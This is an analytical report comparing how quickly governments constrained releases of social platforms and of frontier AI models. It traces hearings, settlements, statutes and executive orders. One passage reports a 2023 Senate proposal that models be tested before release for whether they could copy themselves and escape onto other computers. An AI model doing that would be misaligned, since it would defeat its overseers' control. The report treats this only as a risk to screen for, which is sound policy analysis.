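# How Quickly Governments Turned to Frontier AI Compared with Social Platforms

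## What is being compared, and what counts as a constraint on release

Social platforms are online services, such as Facebook and YouTube, that host and rank what their users post. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. The best known are the successive models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Politicians and executives often compare how governments have treated the two, usually claiming that governments acted late on social media but early on AI.

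The first half of the claim, that governments were slow to act on social platforms, rests mostly on how large the platforms grew while legislatures did little. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that MySpace reached a million monthly users in 2004, Facebook reached a billion in 2012, and more than half the world's population used social media by 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The second half, that governments moved faster on AI, has some support from inside the industry. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, told a 2024 conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he was encouraged to see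 regulators respond faster to AI than they had to social media.

Some people who know the platforms well reject the comparison. A former policy lead at Twitter and Meta, writing in Fortune (2025), argued that governments are repeating their mistakes. They tried to regulate the platforms only when these were already "too big, too embedded, too essential", and AI companies now move just as fast. ITIF instead doubts that early regulation would have produced a better online world, since people still disagree about what they want from platforms and rules have side effects. That argument is about whether speed is desirable, so it is not evidence of whether governments were in fact quick.

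Clegg also warned that regulators tend to treat passing a law as a success in itself, when the test is what the law contains and whether they can apply it consistently. A government can hold an early hearing or pass an early statute without changing anything a company does. Release timing is when, where and to whom a developer makes a model or product available. Because releases can be dated, they offer a way to check whether government action changed what a company did.

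### How platforms and models reach the public

A platform has a launch date, but it keeps changing afterwards and never reaches a finished version. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers change thousands of services that "evolve daily". A change to code or settings typically goes first to a few machines or one small region. Automated checks then monitor error rates, crashes and similar signals there, often comparing them with machines that have not received the change. If the signals stay healthy, the change spreads; if not, most systems roll it back. Every change goes through these checks, so Meta does have a condition on release, but Meta sets it, and does so to keep the service running. A regulator who wanted to approve changes for their effect on users would have new ones to review every day.

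*Quantifying Daily Evolution of Mobile Software Based on Memory Allocator Churn* (2022) contrasts the frequent updates of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter with the older "waterfall" method, in which a company releases a final version after a long development cycle and thorough testing. The release of a frontier model is closer to the waterfall method. The developer trains the model, tests it and releases it under a name and a date. It may offer the model through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or as a file that anyone can download. Because the release is an identifiable event, a legislator can require the developer to take specific steps before it.

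Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define a frontier model more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. Defining the term by relative capability instead avoids an argument over how dangerous each model might be, but the models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is not one now.

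Platforms and models differ in degree. Platforms launch distinct features as well as making small changes, and Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess risks before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Models also change. An analysis in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 noted that further training after the main run can change what a model can do without pushing it over a computing-power threshold. A rule tied to the release of a named model could miss an update that matters more than the release.

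### Five steps from attention to orders

Government actions toward technology companies vary widely in force. The scale below lists the kinds of action from weakest to strongest, with an invented example of each.

1. Attention, such as hearings and summits. *A parliamentary committee questions a developer's chief executive about her next model.*
2. Voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no authority can enforce as such. *The developer promises to let outside experts test the model before release.*
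3. Duties to report or publish. *A statute obliges the developer to publish its safety plan and report serious incidents.*
4. Conditions to be met before release. *The developer may not offer the model until it has filed a risk assessment with a regulator.*
5. Orders to delay, restrict or withdraw. *A ministry tells the developer to switch the model off for users in its country.*

This report classifies a proposal by the step the government has reached, whatever the proposal contains. Marketplace's *Congress hasn’t had the best record of regulating new tech* reported that participants at the Senate hearing of May 2023 floated licences for developing AI models. That proposal counts as step 1 because it was only discussed at a hearing, although a licence itself would be step 4.

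A binding constraint is a requirement that a public authority can enforce against a developer that refuses to comply. Steps 3, 4 and 5 can all contain binding constraints, but only steps 4 and 5 directly constrain when a model is released. A pure reporting duty (step 3) requires the developer to disclose something but lets it release the model whenever it likes. If it fails to disclose, it may owe a fine while the model stays on sale. A pre-release condition (step 4) makes release unlawful until the developer has met the condition. An order (step 5) directly governs whether the model is available.

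Step 4 covers constraints of widely varying strength. A duty to carry out and file an assessment delays a release for as long as the assessment takes. A licence is much stronger, because the regulator can refuse it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that risk assessments should determine whether and how a developer deploys a model, and they considered licensing as one way to enforce this. Nuclear power is a precedent for starting with a strong constraint. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that the United States agreed almost as soon as the technology appeared that it needed a strong regulatory agency.

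Reporting duties can still affect the release date indirectly. If a document is due on or before the day of release, the developer has to finish it first, so the duty works like a small pre-release condition. A published safety plan may also name tests that the developer will run, and skipping them to save time becomes riskier when a regulator can read the plan. Incident reports may give an authority grounds for an order. The strength of these indirect effects matters a good deal in the United States because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

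Voluntary commitments are hard to classify as constraints on release, because many achieve little but some can acquire legal weight. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites a US government scheme for sharing information on cyber threats that many businesses joined, though few of them shared anything useful. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

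The hardest case is US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers of "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, to give the federal government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Yet Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". Outsiders cannot settle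 the matter by reading the framework, because the administration had not published it as of 13 October 2026, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The order is step 2 according to its text. It seems best to keep it there and to treat the pressure behind it as a separate fact that needs evidence in each case. Counting every request from a powerful government as a command would assume in advance that rules moved release dates.

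### Four effects on timing

Government action can shift availability in four ways. Each leaves a pattern in the dates, and each pattern also has innocent explanations.

| Effect | Pattern in the dates | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay everywhere | The release comes later than the developer intended, in all countries | Failed tests, scarce computing power, a rival's launch |
| Delay in one region | People in one place can use the model while people in another cannot | Translation, weak local demand, limited server capacity |
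| Staged release | A selected group gets access before the general public | A commercial trial, limited capacity, the developer's own caution |
| Withdrawal | Access ends after release | A security flaw, high running costs, a newer model |

A worldwide delay is the most consequential of these constraints and the hardest to observe. Measuring it requires knowing when the developer would have released the model without the rule, which nobody can observe. Companies seldom announce target dates, and they miss targets for ordinary reasons. A regional delay is easier to measure because the release elsewhere provides a comparison and the model evidently worked well enough to sell. Staged release makes the release date ambiguous, so both the date for selected users and the date for everyone are needed.

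Withdrawal usually has the clearest date, but it is a practical remedy only while the developer runs the model on machines it controls. Downloaded copies keep working after the developer switches off its own service, which is a reason to impose conditions on downloadable models before release.

### The problem of cause

A model may appear two months late because a rule held it back, because the developer feared a rule that did not yet exist, because the developer was waiting for a better commercial moment, or because the model did not work. Several of these can be true at once.

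An enforceable rule can also leave the release date unchanged. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 April, after 45 days of its own tests. If the law requires a 30-day assessment that can run alongside those tests, the model still comes out on 15 April. If the assessment takes 60 days, the model comes out on 30 April, 15 days later than planned. The rule is equally binding in both cases, but its effect depends on how much testing the developer would have done anyway, which outsiders rarely know.

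A European case about TikTok shows how the line between a company's own decision and a government constraint can blur. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards scheme in its TikTok Lite app without the prior risk assessment that the Digital Services Act required. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the scheme. Two days later TikTok suspended it "voluntarily". On 5 August the Commission made TikTok's commitment to permanently withdraw the scheme legally binding. The timing makes it hard to believe that TikTok suspended the scheme on its own judgement, but someone who looked only for formal orders in April would find none and might conclude that it did.

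Two staged releases in 2026 looked similar from outside but had different causes. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was concerned about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, as TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* notes. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to entities that the federal government had vetted, under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Release dates alone would not show this difference. The legal basis for a restriction can also be unclear even when its cause is known. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a Commerce Department directive, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions the directive's basis in export law.

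Company statements are useful but not fully reliable, because a developer may prefer to blame a regulator for a late product or to describe a decision made under pressure as its own. Fear of a rule is the hardest constraint to investigate, because a company that quietly drops a launch in one country may leave no announcement showing when it did so.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Dated records, such as hearing transcripts and statutes, can establish who acted first and how long each step took, but not whether a company changed its plans. Legal texts show what a developer must do before release and what an authority can do if the developer refuses. They do not show whether the authority would act or whether the developer would have done the same without the law. Audits can show whether companies kept their voluntary promises, but a company that kept one might have done the same without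 the government's request.

Release dates show gaps between regions and between selected users and the public, but not the reasons for them. Case reports of government intervention come closest to explaining the gaps because they record a warning or an order alongside the company's response, but the published cases are the dramatic ones, and the accounts often come from interested parties. Explanatory arguments can suggest why early attention did or did not lead to binding rules, and they are credible to the extent that they fit the other evidence. There is a good case that regulation delayed a particular release when the law contained a relevant condition, the delay occurred only where that law applied, and the developer gave the law as its reason at the time, though few releases are likely to meet all three criteria.

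## The record for social platforms: hearings, settlements and late statutes

The dates only partly support the common account that governments ignored social platforms for about ten years and then rushed to regulate them. A House committee questioned MySpace and Facebook in 2006, nearly every US state had signed an agreement with both companies by May 2008, and from 2012 a federal agency held Facebook to a twenty-year privacy order. For most of the period, though, no government had a statute written for social platforms, and the companies launched new features without seeking approval.

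### Two laws older than the platforms

Congress enacted Section 230 on 8 February 1996, eight years before Facebook launched. Its central sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false and damaging claim about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally cannot sue the site, although a newspaper that printed the same claim as a reader's letter could be liable.

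A second provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. *Liability or Deniability?* (Carson, 2026) traces the provision to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. The trial court in that case held that a service's attempts to moderate exposed it to liability as a publisher, so a company was safer if it moderated nothing.

Section 230 still allows federal criminal charges, copyright suits and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims, but it bars claims under state laws that conflict with it. Congress stated in the law that it aimed to keep the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The only duty the section places on a service is to tell new customers that parental control tools are available to buy. EFF's *Section 230* (2023), a summary by a digital rights group that defends the law, describes the principle as holding people responsible for their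 own words and generally not for those of others.

The courts then widened the protection. Before 1996 a distributor that knew about a particular harmful item and did nothing could be liable for it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court held that Section 230 removed this liability too, so a service that knowingly left up a harmful post remained immune. Carson, who runs an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, told the Senate that later rulings stretched the immunity to algorithmic amplification and product design. He argued that, whether Congress wrote the law too broadly or judges read it too broadly, the result proved "nearly uncorrectable once the industry matured".

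The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of June 2000 kept the test that *Zeran* discarded. Under Article 14, a hosting service is not liable for material a user stores on it if the service does not know the material is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. In the neighbour's case, once the site received a complaint, it would have to remove the material promptly or lose this protection. Article 15 forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor, so a platform could wait for complaints.

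Article 4 of the directive is mentioned less often by commentators but matters more for release timing, because it forbids member states to require prior authorisation for starting an online service. It does not affect licensing schemes that do not specifically target online services, such as those for banks. An EU government that required a social network to get approval before opening would therefore have broken EU law. American law did not expressly ban such a requirement, but did not impose one.

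### Hearings in 2006, agreements in 2008

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee took up social networking on 28 June 2006, the second day of hearings published as *Making the Internet safe for kids* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2006). Representatives of Facebook, the blogging site Xanga and Fox Interactive Media, which owned MySpace, appeared, according to *Congress targets social-networking sites* (McCullagh, 2006). Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked them what it would cost to keep records of users' internet addresses for the police, and said they could do more to detect children who lied about their age. Joe Barton, the committee's Republican chairman, said he thought Congress was tired of talking about child pornography and promised a law against it.

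The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Subcommittee Holds Internet Safety Hearings* (2006) records that Richard Blumenthal, then attorney general of Connecticut, urged Congress to encourage a minimum age of 16 for adult social networking sites and to give the sites incentives to verify ages. Later, as a senator, he said Congress had failed on social media.

On 11 July 2006, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing on the Deleting Online Predators Act. Facebook's chief privacy officer, Chris Kelly, testified, and MySpace declined to send anyone. Fred Upton, who chaired the hearing and backed the bill, called social networking sites "stalking grounds" for predators. According to the hearing transcript, *H.R. 5319, the Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006), the bill would have made schools and libraries that took a federal internet subsidy restrict minors'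 access to the sites, but it placed no duty on the sites themselves. The House passed it by 410 votes to 15 later that month, but it never became law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also testified that June. The FTC (2006) described its approach as consumer education and law enforcement, and pointed parents to safety tips on a government website. Its enforcement was narrow, but in September 2006 Xanga agreed to pay $1 million to settle FTC charges that it had violated a 1998 children's privacy law by collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

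State attorneys general got further than Congress did. On 14 January 2008, attorneys general from 49 states and the District of Columbia announced an agreement with MySpace. They had negotiated for nearly two years and had been threatening to sue, according to NetFamilyNews' *MySpace & 49 attorneys general* (2008). The agreement, reproduced in the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), contains dozens of design measures. MySpace would automatically make the profiles of users under 16 private, prevent adults from adding those users as friends without knowing their last name or email address, and stop users who had registered as under 18 from later changing their age. It also agreed to answer complaints within 72 hours and to pay an independent examiner, approved by the attorneys general, to review its complaint handling for two years.

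Facebook signed a similar agreement on 8 May 2008. The company added more than 40 safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2008). The Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney Generals of 49 States Announce Agreement with Facebook* (2008) lists automatic warnings to children about to give personal information to an unknown adult. The signature pages of the *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety* (Facebook and the Attorneys General, 2008) cover every state except Texas.

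Both agreements changed products, but neither governed launches. The companies and the attorneys general would meet regularly "to discuss in good faith" improvements to design, but the companies still decided which changes to make. The main text sets no penalty for a breach, so the agreements were voluntary commitments, though made under a threat of litigation. It is hard to tell how much the threat achieved, because MySpace had already introduced dozens of safety measures in the year before it signed, and its appendix of design changes consists largely of measures it was already putting in place. The attorneys general may also have had a weaker legal position than they let on, since Section 230 would have obstructed many claims based on what users did to each other.

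### Facebook under federal order

The FTC got around that obstacle by pursuing Facebook over its own promises. In November 2011 it announced a settlement of an eight-count complaint that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. A law that protects services from liability for other people's words offered the company little help against such a complaint.

One allegation was that in December 2009 Facebook redesigned its site so that information users might have set to private, such as their list of friends, became public, without warning them or asking their approval. The settlement required Facebook to obtain users' express consent before any change that overrode their privacy settings, and to submit to outside audits every two years for twenty years. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme that would address risks in developing new products as well as in managing existing ones,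 according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011).

Facebook paid nothing under the FTC's order, as the Wired report in Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Slaps Facebook's Hand Over Privacy Deception* (2011) observed. The order's value lay in the penalties for future violations. Once the Commission made it final on 10 August 2012, each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), which put the number of Facebook users at nearly one billion. This was an enforceable federal constraint on the largest social platform, about eight years after its launch. It applied to some product launches, but it required Facebook to get permission from users, not approval from officials.

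If the FTC's later allegations are right, the order did not restrain Facebook for long. Even when users set their posts to "friends only", Facebook would still pass the information to apps that those friends had installed. The agency alleged that Facebook removed a notice about this from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop the practice, but according to the complaint it was still sharing such data with some developers in June 2018.

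The FTC (2019) announced on 24 July 2019 that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty, which the agency called the largest any company had paid for violating consumers' privacy. The penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) ruled on the proposed order on 23 April 2020.

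The new order regulated product development more closely than anything before it. Under the order (FTC, 2019), Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before implementing it, and must record whether it was approved, approved with conditions or rejected. If the risk is material, as it is for a completely new product or one for minors, Facebook must also write a statement describing the data involved, the risks, the safeguards and any it chose not to adopt. Compliance officers summarise these statements each quarter for the chief executive and an independent assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy.

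The review is a binding condition on release, but the company conducts it and makes the decision. A thorough review could delay a product by weeks, and a perfunctory one by perhaps a day. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) describes dozens of teams working only on privacy and a risk assessment process for the use of data, but this is the company's own account.

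In May 2023 the FTC proposed to close this gap by barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from releasing any new or modified product until the independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. Meta disputed the agency's power to rewrite a settled order. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a November 2024 decision on that question, so the Commission was still dealing with whether it could impose the change eighteen months after proposing it.

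### The turn to statutes

Social media companies had political goodwill for most of these years. CSIS cites surveys from 2015 in which 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the United States, and says opinion began to divide by party with the 2016 election. Germany's parliament passed the first major statute, the Network Enforcement Act, in June 2017. It regulated how quickly social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany removed illegal posts.

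Mark Zuckerberg first testified to Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018, the month after newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. On the second day he appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had heard from Facebook's privacy officer twelve years earlier. The amendment on sex trafficking, the only major limit Congress has placed on Section 230's immunity, became law that day. Congress had been working on it since well before the scandal, so the timing was a coincidence.

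Other governments then passed broader laws.

| Law | Adopted | Main duties began | What platforms must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act | June 2017 | January 2018 | Remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint | €50 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | Act on notices of illegal content; the largest must assess and reduce wider risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
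| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March 2025 | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australia's minimum-age law | November 2024 | December 2025 | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts | A$49.5 million |

The Digital Services Act keeps the old exemption for hosting almost word for word and adds new duties. A platform can therefore be free of liability for a post and still break the law because it never studied how its recommendation system spreads posts of that kind. One of the added duties is to assess critical new functions before deploying them. The British act similarly requires a service to carry out a further risk assessment before it makes any significant change to its design or operation. Under both laws, the platform writes the assessment itself and does not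 need a regulator's approval.

Australia's law affects release more directly than the others because it determines who may have the product. It imposes the age limit Blumenthal suggested to Congress nineteen years earlier. In January 2026 the Australian government said platforms had shut about 4.7 million accounts in the law's first weeks. Some of the children who lost accounts will have opened new ones or moved to services the law does not cover.

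Enforcement has been slower than legislation. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than three years after the law was adopted. It fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Ofcom, the British regulator, started with small sites such as 4chan, which it fined £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information. None of these fines concerned the timing of a launch.

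The United States still has no comparable federal statute. In March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230. *Section 230 at 30* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that senators from both parties wanted to change the law but disagreed about how. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as beyond reform. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opposed full repeal, arguing that platforms afraid of lawsuits would remove more speech. Daphne Keller of Stanford said that today's largest platforms could survive the legal costs of repeal but their smaller rivals could not. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for bereaved parents, said he had had some success without a new statute by suing over design choices such as infinite scrolling instead of over what users posted.

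### Libra and TikTok Lite

On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to launch with partner companies in the first half of 2020. Lawmakers responded faster than they had to any of the company's social products. Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook the same day to stop development, and committees in both houses held hearings on 16 and 17 July. David Marcus, who led the project, promised senators that Facebook would not offer the currency until it had dealt with regulators' concerns and received the necessary approvals.

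Congress passed no law against Libra, and hearings alone could not stop it. Libra differed because payments were already a licensed business. The project's Swiss-based association needed a licence from Switzerland's financial regulator and applied for one in 2020. The project later moved to the United States and arranged for a bank, Silvergate, to issue the currency, which brought in bank supervisors. By then Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left, and the project had shrunk and changed its name to Diem. It sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022 without launching. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

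Libra is good evidence, with some reservations, that existing regulation can keep a technology company's product off the market. No American regulator published a refusal that a court could review, and the project was also damaged when payment companies left. PayPal left first, and Visa and Mastercard followed a week later, after senators had warned them about the scrutiny they would face. Facebook had released social features freely for fifteen years, but it accepted within a month that it would wait for permission to release a currency, because different law applied to that product.

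The Digital Services Act set a weaker kind of condition for TikTok Lite's rewards scheme, requiring TikTok to assess the risks before launch. TikTok launched the scheme in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission worried that the scheme would be addictive, especially for children. On 17 April 2024 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission opened its case on 22 April, and TikTok then suspended the scheme and made a binding promise to withdraw it.

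TikTok launched without complying with the duty to assess, so the duty did not delay the launch, but it did make the remedy quick. It takes a day to show that a company has not handed over a document, while it could take years of study to show that a rewards scheme harms children. The Commission closed the case 105 days after opening it, whereas its action against X took two years to reach a fine. But the case involved one feature in two countries, and TikTok gave up little by dropping it. A company with a major product at stake might have produced a hurried assessment and argued about its quality.

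### Launches that never enter the record

The chronology is strong evidence that some people in government were watching the platforms before 2016. But it lists only government actions, such as hearings, orders and statutes. It leaves out companies' decisions, such as Meta keeping its Threads app out of the EU for five months in 2023, or companies abandoning features after talking to a lawyer.

Since the 2019 order took effect, Facebook has had to list its privacy decisions, which can include rejections, every quarter. These lists would come closer than any statute or hearing transcript to showing which products a rule stopped. They go to the chief executive and the assessor, and to the FTC on request.

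## The first thirteen months after ChatGPT, and the lag measured

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the governments of the European Union's member states agreed on a text for a law on artificial intelligence that already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. They had been negotiating it for months and can hardly have been reacting to ChatGPT. Part of the quick response to frontier AI was therefore under way before ChatGPT's release, which is usually credited with provoking it.

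### A European bill already in progress

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, set requirements for "high-risk" ones and set few or none for the rest. This works for a program built to do one job, such as ranking job applicants, but works badly for a model that can also write poems and debug software, because that model has no single use to classify.

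Specialists had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites a brief by The Future Society, a think tank, on how the Act should define general-purpose AI. The brief's web address dates it to September 2022. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that this followed months of internal negotiations.

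The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) proposed applying certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that could end up inside a high-risk product. These requirements would apply only through a later measure that specified how, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, so the governments postponed deciding what to ask of developers.

ChatGPT's rapid spread "caught European policymakers off-guard", according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and led to significant changes in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits Parliament with introducing the distinction between general-purpose AI and foundation models into the debate, along with specific obligations for foundation models. Parliament wanted to write developers' duties into the law itself, whereas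 under the Council's text developers would have had to wait for a further measure to learn them.

ChatGPT therefore changed what the AI Act would require of model developers, but it did not prompt the Act. It may not have sped up the Act's passage either, since the new requirements became the most contentious part of the negotiations.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The United States had no comparable bill in progress. Fortune (2023) reported that in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind ChatGPT, and an open letter called for a six-month pause to give society time to consider the risks. The Biden administration met the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Microsoft in early May, twelve days before the Senate hearing, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI CEO to testify today before U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2023).

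Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, opened the hearing by playing a recording of a voice that sounded like his. He explained that software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Seventeen years earlier, as a state attorney general, he had urged Congress to encourage age limits on social networks. He now said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

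The three witnesses who testified were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University known for his criticism of current AI.

Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. He would also require each model to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and have independent experts audit the results. A law like this would have imposed a strong pre-release condition.

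Altman narrowed the licensing proposal considerably when Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a scheme able to regulate something so vast. He replied that he wanted licences for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning broadly human-level abilities, rather than for the abilities of existing models. He said that reaching that point might take a long time. On that reading, OpenAI could have gone on releasing models like GPT-4 without a licence.

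Marcus went further, asking for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He told Kennedy that someone needed to look at a product before it reached 100 million people. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on licences, she said some tools might need one.

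Several senators compared AI with social media. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the committee had unanimously approved four bills on online child abuse the week before, after the issue had waited almost two decades for attention. He said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He also said the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down, which made it poorly suited to keeping up with technology. Chris Coons said Congress could not afford to be as late on generative AI as it had been on social media.

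Altman thought the comparison misleading. "This is not social media," he told Senator Amy Klobuchar, explaining that someone using ChatGPT works alone and can check or change the result before it spreads. His strongest evidence for a difference was that OpenAI, as he told Graham, was not claiming the platforms' immunity under Section 230. Marcus pointed out that reproducing content is different from generating it. Chatbot developers could not count on the broad immunity that platforms had started out with.

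Licensing had real support at the hearing. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as senators who backed a federal AI agency. The subcommittee returned to AI in July, a few days after seven companies had given the White House voluntary commitments on safety, and again on 12 September. By then Blumenthal was circulating a framework for legislation and hoped to present a bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress created neither the agency nor the licence. It had turned to AI early but stayed at the first step of the scale, where it had been with social media in 2006.

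### Bletchley Park

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Two days later ministers and officials from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, north of London.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the countries "represented", though strictly speaking nobody signed it. The listed countries include the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the largest European states. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

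In the declaration, the governments accepted that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce risks. The governments also agreed that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The declaration set no conditions on releasing models and gave nobody enforcement powers.

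A second-day session on testing had fewer participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists eleven on the government side, including the United States and the European Union but not China, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The British government used the summit to launch it, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament called it the first in the world. The government created it so that the state could test advanced models itself instead of relying on what companies reported. The institute had no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it depended on companies to give it access. The government also commissioned a report on the science of AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

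Governments took longer to hold a comparable summit on social platforms. The nearest equivalent is probably the Christchurch Call of May 2019, when a group of governments and technology companies promised to act against terrorist material online. It came fifteen years after Facebook's launch and followed a massacre that the gunman had broadcast live on Facebook. The Bletchley summit took place eleven months after ChatGPT's launch and mostly concerned harms that had not yet happened.

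### France, Germany and Italy object

The AI Act had meanwhile entered trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law. Time was short because a European election was due in 2024. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that the negotiators were supposed to finish by 6 December.

Talks on the EU AI Act nearly collapsed in the second week of November. At a technical meeting, representatives of some governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly left two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. In the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that on leaving the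 room he would have put the chance of the law passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". The article reports that France and Germany led the objections, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, a French start-up.

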